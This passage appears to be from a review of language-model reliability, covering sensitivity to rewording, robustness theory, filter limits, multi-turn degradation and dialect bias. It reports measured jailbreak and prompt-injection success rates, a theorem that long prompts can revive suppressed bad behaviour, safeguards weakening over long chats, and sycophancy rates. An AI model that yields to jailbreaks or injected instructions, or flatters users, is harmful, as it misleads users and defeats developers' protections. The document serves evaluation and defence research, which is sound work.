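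*Sense and Sensitivity* repeated the exercise with five later models and ten physicians. For each case, the models decided whether the patient could manage at home, needed a visit, or needed a test or referral. On the original messages, GPT-4o agreed with the majority of physicians 91.7% of the time, slightly more often than individual physicians did (90.5%). Rewriting these messages in more emotional or colloquial language lowered its accuracy by 10.1 points. Qwen2.5-32B lost 15.9 points, but the medical model MedGemma-27B lost at most 3.6 points under any rewrite.

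Because a rewrite might have changed the medical picture, the researchers repeated the analysis on only the cases where the physicians' majority recommendation stayed the same. Averaged over the rewrites, GPT-4o still lost 3.6 points and Qwen2.5-32B lost 13.0, while the physicians gained 0.8. Selecting cases this way makes the physicians look steadier than they are, so the comparison with them is somewhat unfair, but it does not explain why the models got worse.

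Changes in tone make models' medical advice less reliable, but the two studies do not establish a consistent bias toward too much care or too little. In the 2025 experiments, rewriting tended to make models recommend less care. In the 2026 experiments, most models recommended unnecessary care more often than physicians did, and rewriting often increased this tendency.

### Emotional stories and fixed rules

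Emotional language has much less influence when an explicit rule decides the case. In *The Paradox of Robustness*, Chun and Elkins (2026) gave eight models, including GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, nine invented cases about loans, grade appeals and emergency triage. In one case, a lender requires a credit score of 680 and the applicant has 672, so the correct decision is to refuse the loan. One version adds a vivid story of hardship, and another adds a neutral passage of similar length on a topic such as botanical gardens. A third raises the score to 700 to check that the models respond when a relevant fact changes.

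Across 14,618 responses, approval rates with the emotional and neutral passages differed by only 0.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to +1.4). With paraphrases, a small average difference hides many changes in opposite directions, but here only 2.9% of matched pairs received different decisions. The models did change their decisions when the facts changed, reaching the new correct decision 82% of the time. Most of the failures came from two grade-appeal cases about documentation.

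Even when Chun and Elkins removed the instruction to ignore the story, the shift was only 1.0 point, so the models were probably not just obeying that instruction. When they also deleted the rules against considering personal stories and placed the story among the facts of the case, the shift was 2.4 points, with an interval from −1.1 to +5.8, so a modest effect remains possible there. They also tried unusual cutoffs, such as a credit score of 723, in case the models had memorised the standard ones, but the stories still made practically no difference.

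Chun and Elkins describe the effect as about a hundred times smaller than in people. The human studies they cite found effects that would move a 50% approval rate to between 65% and 86%. The hundredfold figure is only a rough comparison, because those studies used other tasks and nobody gave these nine cases to human decision-makers.

The effect was uncertain or small in some cases. In an academic case that turned on whether a student had made "substantial progress", the emotional story raised approvals by 8.2 points, but the interval runs from −1.5 to +17.9, which includes zero. In another set of cases, about immigration, the overall shift was 0.8 points, though it was 6.1 for the small model Llama-3-8B.

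These findings are compatible with the medical ones. A loan rule requires the model to compare two numbers, and a hardship story changes neither. A patient's message usually has no such cutoff, and changing its tone changes the description of the symptoms. The results probably differ more because of the task than because of the models, since Llama-3.3-70B was tested in both settings. Emotional stories shifted its rule-bound decisions by a statistically insignificant 0.8 points, but rewriting patients' messages lowered its accuracy by 3.5 points even where the physicians' recommendation stayed the same.

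### Where newer models are steadier

Larger and newer models handle paraphrased maths problems much better. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, the original wording and most paraphrases gave different results on 12.7% of school maths problems for GPT-3.5, but on only 3.1% for GPT-4.1. Within the Qwen-3 family, the rate fell from 17.7% for the smallest model to 4.1% for the largest. Models have improved less on obscure facts, where GPT-4.1 still had a rate of 13.9%.

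Whether reasoning before answering makes a model more robust to rewording depends on the task. Faghih and colleagues switched on the reasoning mode in six sizes of Qwen3. On school maths, the share of problems solved under every wording rose in all six models, and by more than accuracy did. On the general-knowledge test MMLU, average accuracy fell by 3.0 points, and the share of questions answered correctly under every wording fell by 10.9 points.

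Sensitivity to wording was still easy to find in late 2026. *DoubtBench* (2026) gave several open models 330 tasks, each written in a standard form, in a restructured form and as a scenario. On average, correctness agreed across the three forms 81.3% of the time. The typing-error results for GPT-5.4 show that the problem isn't confined to small models, although none of these experiments included GPT-6 Astra.

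A model can also respond consistently to reworded requests and still be wrong. *PersistBench* (2026), which tests how models use stored memories about a user, paraphrased 50 of its test cases. The rate of sycophancy stayed at 52% for GPT-5.2 and 100% for Gemini 3 Pro.

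## Worst-case inputs and the limits of guarantees

Users encounter the failures described so far by accident. Some users search for failures deliberately, for instance to get help that the developer has forbidden. The risk from these users depends on whether a failing input exists and how hard it is to find, and much less on how often ordinary users would encounter it.

### Averages and maxima

The average failure rate is the sum of P(x)·e(x) over all inputs, where P(x) is an input's share of traffic and e(x) is the chance that the system fails on it. The worst-case rate is the largest e(x) in a stated set of inputs. If a system always fails on one input that makes up a millionth of ordinary traffic, and never fails on any other, its average failure rate is one in a million, but an attacker who knows that input can make it fail every time.

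An attacker who doesn't know a worst-case input can search for one. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 0.1%, 1,000 attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success, and 5,000 have a 99.3% chance. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from each refusal may need far fewer.

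Researchers often use a measure that averages over inputs but considers the worst permitted alteration of each one. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) defines robust error as the probability that a randomly drawn input has at least one permitted alteration that causes a mistake. Suppose every request has 100 permitted wordings and the system fails on exactly one wording of each request. Its error rate is 1% on wordings picked at random, but its robust error is 100%.

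A claim of worst-case robustness means little until someone states which changes to the input it covers. For images, researchers usually limit how much each pixel may change, but nobody has an equally clear limit for conversation.

### Why robust learning can need more data

Schmidt and colleagues showed that data sufficient for ordinary accuracy can be far too little for robust accuracy. In their main model, a learner sorts points into two classes using d numerical features. Each feature averages about 1 in one class and about -1 in the other. The random noise in each feature is proportional to d^(1/4), so when there are many features, the noise in any single one is much larger than its signal.

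One labelled example is still enough, with high probability, to keep the error rate at or below 1%. The learner keeps the example as a template, multiplies it by each new point, feature by feature, and adds up the products. The signal contributes about d to this sum, and the noise mostly cancels out.

An attacker who can shift every feature by a small amount ε can push all d products the wrong way at once. The template is mostly noise, with entries of typical size about d^(1/4), so the attack changes the sum by about ε·d·d^(1/4). This exceeds the signal once ε is larger than about d^(−1/4). Averaging n examples divides the noise in the template by √n, so the learner withstands the attack only when n exceeds roughly ε²√d. For a fixed ε, a problem with 100 times as many features needs ten times as many examples.

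Schmidt and colleagues proved that with fewer than about ε²√d/log d examples, every learning method, however sophisticated, has a robust error of nearly one half, close to random guessing. The examples leave too much uncertainty about the true averages, and an attacker can use that uncertainty to make the two classes look alike.

The size of the gap depends on the data. In a second model, every feature is either +1 or −1. Rounding each altered feature to the nearer value undoes any shift smaller than 1, and one training example is again enough. Real images can be much harder. One network was trained to resist attacks on images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. It learned to classify its training images correctly even under attack, but on new images its accuracy was about 87% without an attack and 47% with one.

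Much of the extra data can be unlabelled. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, trained an ordinary classifier on a small labelled set, used it to label many more examples, and trained a robust classifier on the result. In the model of Schmidt and colleagues, this procedure needs only as many human labels as ordinary learning does, although the total number of examples stays high. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) contains a similar proof. Labels matter less here because part of robustness is giving the same answer when the input changes slightly. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, separate this consistency from accuracy and point out that developers can improve it without knowing the right answers.

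With 500,000 extra unlabelled images, Carmon and colleagues raised accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 to 62.5%, from 57.4% for the best earlier method. But when they used the same images in ordinary training, accuracy was 96.4% without an attack and zero with one. In their theoretical model, the learner needs four times as many unlabelled examples if only half of them are relevant to the task. In *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) proved that in some simple models, more data makes robustly trained classifiers fall further behind standard ones on unaltered inputs.

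These results undermine the inference from high accuracy on ordinary inputs to robustness, but they do not establish how much data a conversational system needs. The remedy is also harder to apply to language, because a stability check assumes that altering the input leaves the right answer unchanged. That assumption is safe for an invisible change to a photograph but not always for a change of wording.

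### Rare behaviour and long prompts

Post-training usually makes unwanted behaviour rare without removing it completely. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that under certain assumptions, a long enough prompt can bring such behaviour back. They write the model's output distribution as a mixture,

P = α·P₋ + (1 − α)·P₊,

where P₋ is a badly behaved component, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the weight of the bad component before any prompt. A prompt changes the weights by Bayes' rule, in favour of whichever component makes the prompt more probable. If each sentence multiplies the odds of the bad component by about e^β, the odds after n sentences are about α/(1 − α)·e^(βn).

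Because this growth is exponential, making the behaviour rarer helps little. With β at 0.5, a component with a weight of one in a million reaches even odds after about 28 sentences. Making its weight a thousand times smaller raises that only to about 41 sentences. Under some further assumptions, Wolf and colleagues extend the result to models that begin with protective instructions from the developer and to conversations in which each message is short.

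Any probability distribution can be split into two parts, so assuming a mixture is harmless by itself. The questionable assumption is that the bad component stays distinguishable from the good one by at least β per sentence, however long the text becomes. For example, a model might produce an offensive sentence one time in a million regardless of what came before. The behaviour never disappears, but no prompt makes it more common, because the model has no persistently offensive component for a prompt to bring out. The theorem also doesn't cover a model that reliably returns to good behaviour after bad text.

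Wolf and colleagues tested their assumptions on the LLaMA family of models and found that suitable prompts made the output converge on a bad component. They also saw preliminary signs that training on human ratings increases β, which would make the bad behaviour rarer but easier to bring back. Those models are old, and the experiments can't show whether later training methods have the same effect. The theorem also sets no limit on prompt length, whereas real systems do, and they may end a conversation or filter a reply before the bad behaviour appears.

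### When an exact filter can exist

A developer might accept some bad outputs from a language model and rely on a filter to catch them. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) ask when a filter can be exact, meaning that it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. They assume that the model can produce any finite text. An exact filter then exists if and only if the set of forbidden outputs is decidable, meaning that some algorithm always finishes and correctly determines whether a text is forbidden.

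An algorithm that decides whether a text is in the set can serve as the filter. Conversely, someone with an exact filter can classify any text by running the model on every prompt, with every sequence of random choices, until it produces that text, and then applying the filter. This procedure always finishes, so the set is decidable. If the set is undecidable, every filter makes infinitely many mistakes, because a programmer could make a filter with finitely many mistakes exact by adding a list of exceptions.

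An algorithm can check whether a text contains a banned phrase, but no algorithm can determine for every program whether it would ever perform a harmful action. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives the example of a program that searches for an even number above two that is not the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action only if it finds one. The program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, so approving it with certainty would require proving the conjecture.

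Amer and colleagues state that their theorem does not make filters ineffective. If outputs have a maximum length, as they do in practice, the forbidden set is finite and an exact filter exists in principle, although no general method constructs it. The theorem also sets no minimum for the average error. For any mix of outputs, a filter that passes only the permitted members of a large enough finite list blocks everything forbidden, and its probability of wrongly blocking a permitted output can be as small as the developer likes. Pérez-Acle's simulations with 2.2 million random programs also suggest that difficult cases are mostly constructed on purpose.

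Undecidability is probably not the main problem for many conversational policies. For example, a rule against humiliating the user is hard to enforce because people disagree about what it forbids, whereas the theorem takes the forbidden set as given. Amer and colleagues prove a result about harmful messages, but only for an idealised recipient who carries out any encoded program exactly, with unlimited time and memory. They note that this is not a theorem about persuasion.

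Some rules can be enforced exactly at a different point in the system. If an assistant can delete files, a monitor that checks every action and can stop it can block all deletions without predicting anything from the text. Pérez-Acle also shows that a time limit makes every rule about a program's behaviour decidable. However, a checker that is always right must run for nearly the whole time limit on some programs.

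A low average error gives little protection if attackers choose the inputs. Amer and colleagues show that if a share a of uses are attacks, a share s of attacks succeed, and each success costs at least L, the expected loss per use is at least a·s·L. With one attack in 10,000 uses, a success rate of one half and a cost of $100,000, the expected loss is at least $5 per use, no matter how well the filter handles other uses. They recommend that policies specify a tolerated error rate for a stated mix of uses and a stated adversary, which testers can check.

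### Measured strength of defences

The best defences became much harder to break during 2025. For the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published that December, experts tried to find universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that work across a range of forbidden requests. This took 10 minutes on one leading system and more than seven hours on another released six months later. The institute still found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested.

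Both of those tests concerned biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reports that breaking safeguards took about five hours for biological misuse but only 10 minutes for other harmful requests. More capable models were not reliably safer, since capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness in data from a public attack competition. The institute concludes that robustness depends mostly on how much effort developers put into defences.

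OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attacks seeking help with cyber misuse, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI expects the added safeguards to slow or stop some legitimate work, including defensive security research.

Other tests cover prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material that the system reads while working for a user. In OpenAI's internal tests, the failure rate per query fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. On a harder external set of 1,810 selected attacks, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The internal figure is an average over queries, and if attempts were independent, a failure rate of 0.21% would still give an attacker an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 tries.

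Cost is another way to measure an attacker's effort. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker using its automated tools would spend to find a jailbreak that worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. For Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to cover every domain tested, and jailbreaking Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300. FAR.AI found no such jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. These figures assume a low-effort attacker, and FAR.AI warns that they do not certify any model as secure. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, for example, describes a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

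Claude Fable 5 also held up well in a public contest that paid people to break its safeguards. SC Media reports that contestants made about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. They found no universal jailbreak and only two that worked on specific, fairly simple tasks. Even if the attempts had been independent, finding no universal jailbreak in 100,000 attempts would show with 95% confidence only that the success rate per attempt was below about 0.003%. Later attackers may try things that no contestant did. According to AI Frontiers, an alleged jailbreak for a narrow range of cyber tasks led the US government to shut down access to the model days after its launch. Anthropic has since restored access and published a draft scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks.

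## Why reliability falls over many turns

A conversation can also go wrong when nobody is attacking the system and every message is ordinary. Models that do a task well when the user describes it in one message often do it badly when the user spreads the same description over several turns.

### One task, several messages

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, took 600 instructions from standard tests and split each into pieces. One instruction is a school maths problem about Jay, who wants 60 snowballs for a snowball fight. He can make 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready, then gives one fact per message. If the melting comes last, a model that answers just before that message will calculate three hours and then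 have to abandon that answer.

A simulated user (a language model playing the part of a person) revealed at most one piece of the instruction per turn and reworded it to fit the conversation. On tasks with a right answer, the conversation ended as soon as the model gave that answer, so a model could make several attempts and needed only one to be right. The team tested 15 models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The six tasks were writing code, database queries, commands for other software, maths, captions for tables, and summaries of about twenty documents. With ten runs per instruction, the test included over 200,000 conversations.

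In their summary, Laban and colleagues say the average score fell from about 90 to 65. The drop was much larger on some tasks. Averaged over the 15 models, the score fell from 88 to 36 for database queries, from 90 to 51 for software commands, from 87 to 60 for maths and from 72 to 51 for code. The 39% drop in the paper's abstract is the average share of its single-message score that a model lost on a task.

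The wording of the pieces explains little of this drop. When the models received all the pieces as a list in one message, they kept 95% of their original score. Extra turns also don't always reduce performance. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translated a German document about equally well whether they got it whole or two sentences at a time, because each sentence depends little on the others. The drop seems to require a task in which a later message changes the whole answer. Two turns are enough to cause it in such tasks. When the team split 31 instructions into anywhere from two to eight pieces, both models were already much less reliable with two.

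Simulated conversations are an imperfect guide to real ones. The simulated users revealed exactly one fact per message, which real users seldom do. But real users also change their minds, misunderstand replies and leave out information, and none of this happened in the simulations. Laban and colleagues expect models to do worse in real conversations than in their simulations. They also checked 200 conversations by hand and found that the simulator's errors had disadvantaged the model in less than 2% of them.

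### Able but unreliable

Laban and colleagues compared the ten runs of each instruction to see what kind of loss this was. They define aptitude as the 90th percentile of the ten scores, which is close to the model's best, and unreliability as the 90th percentile minus the 10th. Suppose a model solves the same six of ten problems in every run. Its average score and average aptitude are both 60, and its unreliability is zero. If it instead solves each problem in six of its ten runs, its average score is still 60, but its aptitude and unreliability are both 100.

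Splitting the instructions lowered aptitude by 16% on average and raised unreliability by 112%. A good run and a bad run of the same instruction now differed by about 50 points. The models could usually still do the task, but whether they did it in a given conversation was partly luck. (On a pass-or-fail task, two successes in ten runs are enough for an aptitude of 100, so high aptitude is little comfort to someone who has only one conversation.)

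Some of this unreliability comes from randomness in how the model chooses words. When the researchers minimized that randomness, GPT-4o's unreliability on complete instructions fell from 17.8 points to 2.8. On instructions split across turns, it stayed at about 30 points, even when they also minimized the simulated user's randomness. Small variations remain at that setting, and one different word in an early turn can change the rest of the conversation.

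The two reasoning models in the test, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, declined about as much as the others. Their replies were a third longer on average, which may have made the decline worse.

### Four proposed causes

Laban and colleagues suggest that models answer too soon. In the code and maths conversations, the average score was 30.9 when the model first offered a complete answer in the opening fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. A model that answers early has to fill in missing details with assumptions that later messages may contradict.

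Models also seem to build on their earlier attempts when they should start again. Even the correct programs were 27% longer when the instructions came in pieces, probably because they contained leftover code from earlier versions.

The third proposed cause is that models neglect the middle of the conversation. In the summary task, the user supplied new documents at each turn. At the eighth turn, 20% of the citations in the models' summaries were to documents from that turn, compared with 8% each for documents from the second and third turns.

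In long replies, the model may add assumptions that it later confuses with the user's requirements. On five of the six tasks, conversations with the shortest replies scored 10–50% higher than those with the longest.

The length comparison is better controlled than the timing comparison because it uses runs of the same model on the same instruction. The timing comparison mixes easy and hard instructions, and models may answer early more often on some kinds than on others. But all four findings are correlations. To establish a cause, researchers have to change something in the conversation and see whether the score changes.

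### Restating the information

One such change is to remind the model what the user has told it. Laban and colleagues tried this with two models on four tasks. The table gives the average scores.

| How the model received the instruction | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, in its original wording | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
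| One piece per turn, then a final message restating them all | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| One new piece per turn, with all earlier pieces repeated | 61.8 | 65.3 |

Restating everything in the final message recovered about half of the loss. In real use, nobody knows which message will be the last, so repeating everything at every turn is more realistic. Repeating at every turn recovered 31% of the loss for GPT-4o-mini and only 18% for GPT-4o.

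GPT-4o scored 14 points lower after the final restatement than when it received the same pieces of information in one message. The difference was the earlier conversation, which included the model's own wrong answers. Laban and colleagues therefore advise users to start a new conversation when one goes wrong and to put all their requirements in the first message.

### Replacing the model's earlier replies

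Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested whether the earlier replies cause the decline. They used the same six tasks on five models, some of them much newer. All five still did worse when the instructions came in pieces. On a scale of 0 to 100, GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points, Grok 4.5 lost 16.4, GPT-4o lost 19.3, DeepSeek V3.2 lost 21.1 and Qwen3-14B lost 22.4. Grok scored highest on complete instructions but lost more points than Luna when they came in pieces.

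The researchers then took 2,973 finished conversations, kept the user's messages, replaced every reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write the last reply again. The average score rose by 2.7 points, from 55.0 to 57.7 (95% confidence interval for the increase: 1.3 to 4.1). The five models had lost 18.6 points on average, so replacing their earlier replies recovered only about a seventh of the loss.

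The small average combines large gains and large losses. Scores rose by 22.3 points for software commands and fell by 13.3 for code, perhaps because an earlier draft of a program is often worth keeping. Four models improved, but DeepSeek V3.2 lost 14.9 points. On the pass-or-fail tasks, the change made 303 of 595 failed conversations succeed and 195 of 1,329 successful ones fail.

Shorter conversations do not explain the gains. In a subset of 264 conversations, the researchers repeated "Acknowledged" until each replacement had as many words as the original reply, and the improvement was nearly the same (6.8 points, against 6.9 with the single word). The replays may understate the harm of earlier replies. The simulated user wrote its messages in response to the original replies, so a message such as "yes" may answer a question that was removed.

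Li and colleagues also took 237 conversations where splitting the instruction had lowered the score, replaced one reply at a time, and let the model continue from there. In 63.7% of these conversations, at least one replacement improved the result. Most replacements changed nothing. On average, replacing a reply improved the result at 31.5% of the positions in a conversation and worsened it at 10.8%.

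The 63.7% overstates the influence of single replies. Each conversation got about six attempts at improvement, and since the researchers had chosen conversations that went badly, some would have gone better the next time anyway. To allow for this, they replayed 40 of the Qwen3-14B conversations both with and without each replacement. The replacements still raised the score by 8.5 points more than a plain replay did (interval 2.7 to 15.4). So some earlier replies do cause later failures, but it is hard to tell which ones in advance. A reply's distance from the end of the conversation was almost unrelated to whether replacing it helped, so a program that drops the oldest replies would often drop the wrong ones.

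### Follow-up questions from real patients

A model's score can fall over many turns because the later questions are harder, even if the conversation has not confused the model. Laban and Li ruled out this explanation by keeping the task the same, but in real conversations the questions change.

In *ThReadMed-QA*, Munnangi and Savage (2026) tested five models on 238 exchanges from a Reddit forum where patients ask verified doctors questions and then follow up. They gave the models one question at a time and had GPT-4o grade each reply against the doctor's. GPT-5 averaged 75.2 out of 100 on the first question and 59.0 on the third. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 72.3 to 47.3. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B started lower and lost seven to nine points.

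The researchers then replaced the models' earlier replies with the doctors' own. GPT-5's score on the third question dropped further, to 50.0, and GPT-4o and Llama also did worse. Only Haiku improved clearly, by 3.6 points. If the models' earlier mistakes had been the main problem, the scores should have recovered much of what they had lost. Munnangi and Savage conclude that follow-up questions are harder in themselves.

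That is probably most of the explanation, though the grading may have contributed. The doctors' replies averaged 62 words and GPT-5's averaged 386. A model that imitates the doctors' short replies in the conversation may leave out a warning that the grading requires.

### How errors might accumulate

If a system fails on 2% of turns and failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure in 30 turns is 1 − 0.98^30, or about 45%.

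If failures are not independent, the same 2% failure rate could affect as few as 2% of conversations, when all the failures occur in a few conversations that fail at every turn, or as many as 60%, when no conversation has more than one failure. Assuming independence is convenient and gives a result between these extremes, but the assumption is doubtful because some users ask about subjects the system handles badly, and a wrong reply becomes part of the input for the next one.

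The medical exchanges show this clustering. After a wrong reply, the next reply was also wrong 35–44% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 6–22% after a fully correct reply. For GPT-5, the rates were 38.6% and 6.3%. Munnangi and Savage call this error propagation, but a patient with a difficult case would produce the same pattern even if earlier errors had no effect on later ones.

Theorists have studied accumulating errors in imitation learning, where a learner copies an expert's decisions from recorded examples. Pretraining a language model is a case of this, with the writers of the text as the experts. Let H be the number of steps, and let ε be the chance that the learner makes its first mistake at any given step. A mistake can lead to a situation that never occurs in the examples, and there the learner may do badly at every remaining step. A first mistake at step 1 can spoil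 H steps, one at step 2 can spoil H − 1, and so on, so the expected number of bad steps is at most

ε·(H + (H − 1) + … + 1) = ε·H(H + 1)/2.

Doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples this bound. With ε at 0.1%, the bound is 0.47 bad steps out of 30 and 1.83 out of 60. A learner that always recovered immediately would have only 0.03 and 0.06 bad steps.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) report in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that earlier work proved such quadratic growth can occur, even in an environment with only three states. But they showed that it need not occur for a learner trained, as language models are, to reduce −log p. The logarithm of a sequence's probability is the sum of the logarithms for its steps, so this training limits the chance of departing from the expert anywhere in the sequence. With n recorded sequences and N candidate models, that chance is at most roughly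 log N/n, however long the sequences are. A departure can lose at most the total reward available in the sequence, R, so the expected loss is at most roughly R·log N/n. If each step is worth up to one point, R equals the sequence length, H, and the bound grows in proportion to the length instead of its square.

This result assumes that one of the candidate models matches the expert exactly, that the expert always makes the same choice in the same situation, and that the learner uses one model for all steps. But people do not always continue the same text in the same way. For experts who choose partly at random, Foster and colleagues proved that quadratic growth is unavoidable in general, though growth becomes linear again under a condition close to the ability to recover from mistakes. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, making the task longer did not increase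 the learner's loss relative to the total at stake. Simplified experiments with text gave a similar but less clear result.

*Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that some candidate matches the data exactly. It describes a model that must use a single setting for two kinds of sequence, each H symbols long. One kind is common, and the other makes up only 1/H of the data. A setting that ignored the rare kind would get only that 1/H wrong. But −log p adds up over all H symbols, so the penalty for predicting a rare sequence badly is proportional to H, which cancels out its rarity. Training therefore reduces accuracy on the common kind to fit the rare one. The resulting error can be about H times that of the best available setting, even with unlimited data.

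Jiang and colleagues found a fast learning method that limits this factor to about √H. They also proved, under a standard assumption about computational hardness, that no fast method restricted to the same set of models can do better in general. For sequences 100 times as long, the worst-case factor grows a hundredfold with ordinary training and tenfold with their method.

Correcting the conversation along the way would not remove these errors, because they do not come from the model's earlier mistakes. The proofs do not predict how fast an assistant gets worse, because they concern very simple models that choose between two symbols, and because H counts symbols rather than turns.

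Under this theory, long conversations can still succeed. Much depends on whether a system recovers after a mistake, and the experiments with split instructions suggest that current models often do not.

### Drift in character and safeguards

Developers also train assistants to keep a certain character and follow safety policies, and both behaviors can weaken during a conversation. Persona drift is a gradual move away from the character the developer specified. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites an experiment in which LLaMA-2-70B, an older model, drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself.

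Reliability seems to depend on what the user talks about as well as how long the conversation lasts. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) identifies a direction in a model's internal activity that indicates how closely the model keeps to its usual assistant character. The researchers compared the content of 15,000 user messages with the model's position on this axis in its next reply. Requests for technical explanations, how-to guides, revisions and other well-defined tasks kept the model close to its usual character. Emotional disclosures, questions about the model's own inner experience and requests to write in someone else's voice made it drift away. A long debugging session may therefore cause less drift than a short exchange about loneliness. Drift on this measure is not always a fault, since users sometimes ask the model to write as a different character.

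In *RoleBreak*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether voice systems can stay in an assigned role. They wrote 310 spoken conversations, averaging about 22 turns, in which the user sometimes challenges the role or its safety rules. On average, the best of nine systems, a chain built around the language model Qwen3.5-27B, first broke character at turn 10.4 and first broke a safety requirement at turn 11.6. With the smallest model in the same chain, these failures came at turns 6.0 and 7.7. Another system, PersonaPlex, met between 50% and 56% of the requirements for its role, depending on whether the user sounded neutral, sad, happy or angry when saying the same words.

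The first-failure figures show that long conversations give a system many chances to fail, but not that the system gets worse over time. A system with a constant 8% chance of breaking character at every turn would also first do so at about turn 10, on average, in conversations of this length. To show deterioration, researchers would have to put the same challenge early in some conversations and late in others.

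In *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), simulated users began mildly confused about a moral problem and became steadily angrier and more dismissive. The chatbots generally stayed polite, but as the emotion escalated they became more likely to moralise rigidly, repeat themselves or let sympathy override their ethical advice. Because emotion and turn number rose together by design, the experiment cannot separate the effect of the users' emotion from that of the conversation's length.

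The most direct evidence about safeguards comes from OpenAI, which acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations because "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but after many messages give an answer that breaks its rules.

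OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable on a new set of long conversations that the company chose because they were likely to cause failures. If each reply is 95% reliable and failures are independent, a conversation with 20 such replies has a 64% chance of containing at least one failure. Ordinary conversations should fail much less often, because few of their turns are this difficult.

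A system can also fail by giving too little weight to earlier turns. A request that looks harmless by itself may look dangerous given what the user said earlier. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes an update that trains ChatGPT to connect requests with this earlier context. In the company's tests of long conversations, safe replies improved by 50% in cases involving suicide or self-harm and by 16% in cases involving harm to others. Laban and colleagues recommend starting a new conversation when a task has gone wrong, but this can leave the model without earlier warning signs. OpenAI therefore also has a model write short, temporary notes about serious safety concerns, which ChatGPT can use in later conversations.

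## Unequal treatment by dialect and stated identity

Two users can ask for the same thing and get replies of different quality because one of them writes in a minority dialect, has a certain name or has mentioned their race. Neither is likely to notice, since each sees only their own conversation.

### Changing only the speaker

Researchers test for unequal treatment by keeping the request fixed, changing only the dialect, name or stated identity, and comparing the replies. The method comes from linguistics, where researchers play recordings in different dialects and ask listeners to judge the speakers.

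Suppose graders score the replies to both versions of each request. The average difference between the two scores measures bias toward one version. The average absolute difference measures how much scores change with the speaker's dialect or stated identity, in either direction. If half the pairs favour one version by a point and half favour the other by a point, the first measure is zero and the second is one. As with paraphrases, researchers also need to know how much replies vary when the same request is repeated.

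The test assumes that both versions should get the same reply, which isn't always true. If a user who has mentioned living in Singapore asks how much tax they owe, a good assistant applies Singapore's rules. Researchers therefore have to decide whether the detail they change should affect the answer.

A user's dialect shouldn't change the facts in a reply or the system's willingness to help, but it is less clear whether the system should reply in that dialect. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which speakers of African American English rated a chatbot that used their dialect as less desirable and less trustworthy than one that used standard English. Speakers differ in what they want, so an assistant that always copies the user's dialect would probably annoy many of them.

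### African American English in the training text

African American English is a variety of English with its own consistent rules, spoken by many but not all African Americans. For example, speakers can leave out "is" or "are" where standard English allows a contraction, as in "She happy". Researchers have tested how several components of conversational systems handle this dialect, so its treatment can be traced from the training text to the reply.

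In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) used an automatic classifier to look for African American Language in 12 open collections of pretraining text. The dialect's share of documents ranged from 0.007% (about 63,000 of 968 million) to 0.18% in a collection with relatively little filtering. A further collection, limited to educational text, had 0.0009%.

These figures are rough. Three native speakers checked a sample of the texts and found features of the dialect in only 23–45% of them, depending on how confident the classifier was. Oddly, the share was lowest where the classifier was most confident. Many of the false matches were lists of search terms and the names of rappers. The true share of dialect texts could therefore be even lower, although the classifier may also have missed some.

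Developers remove some African American English when they clean training data. Deas and colleagues tested 16 automatic filters for language, toxicity and quality, and 13 were more likely to remove African American English than the English associated with white Americans. They also found that a simple list of banned words removed about 8% of all documents in the C4 collection, but 37% of those that a classifier had labelled as African American English.

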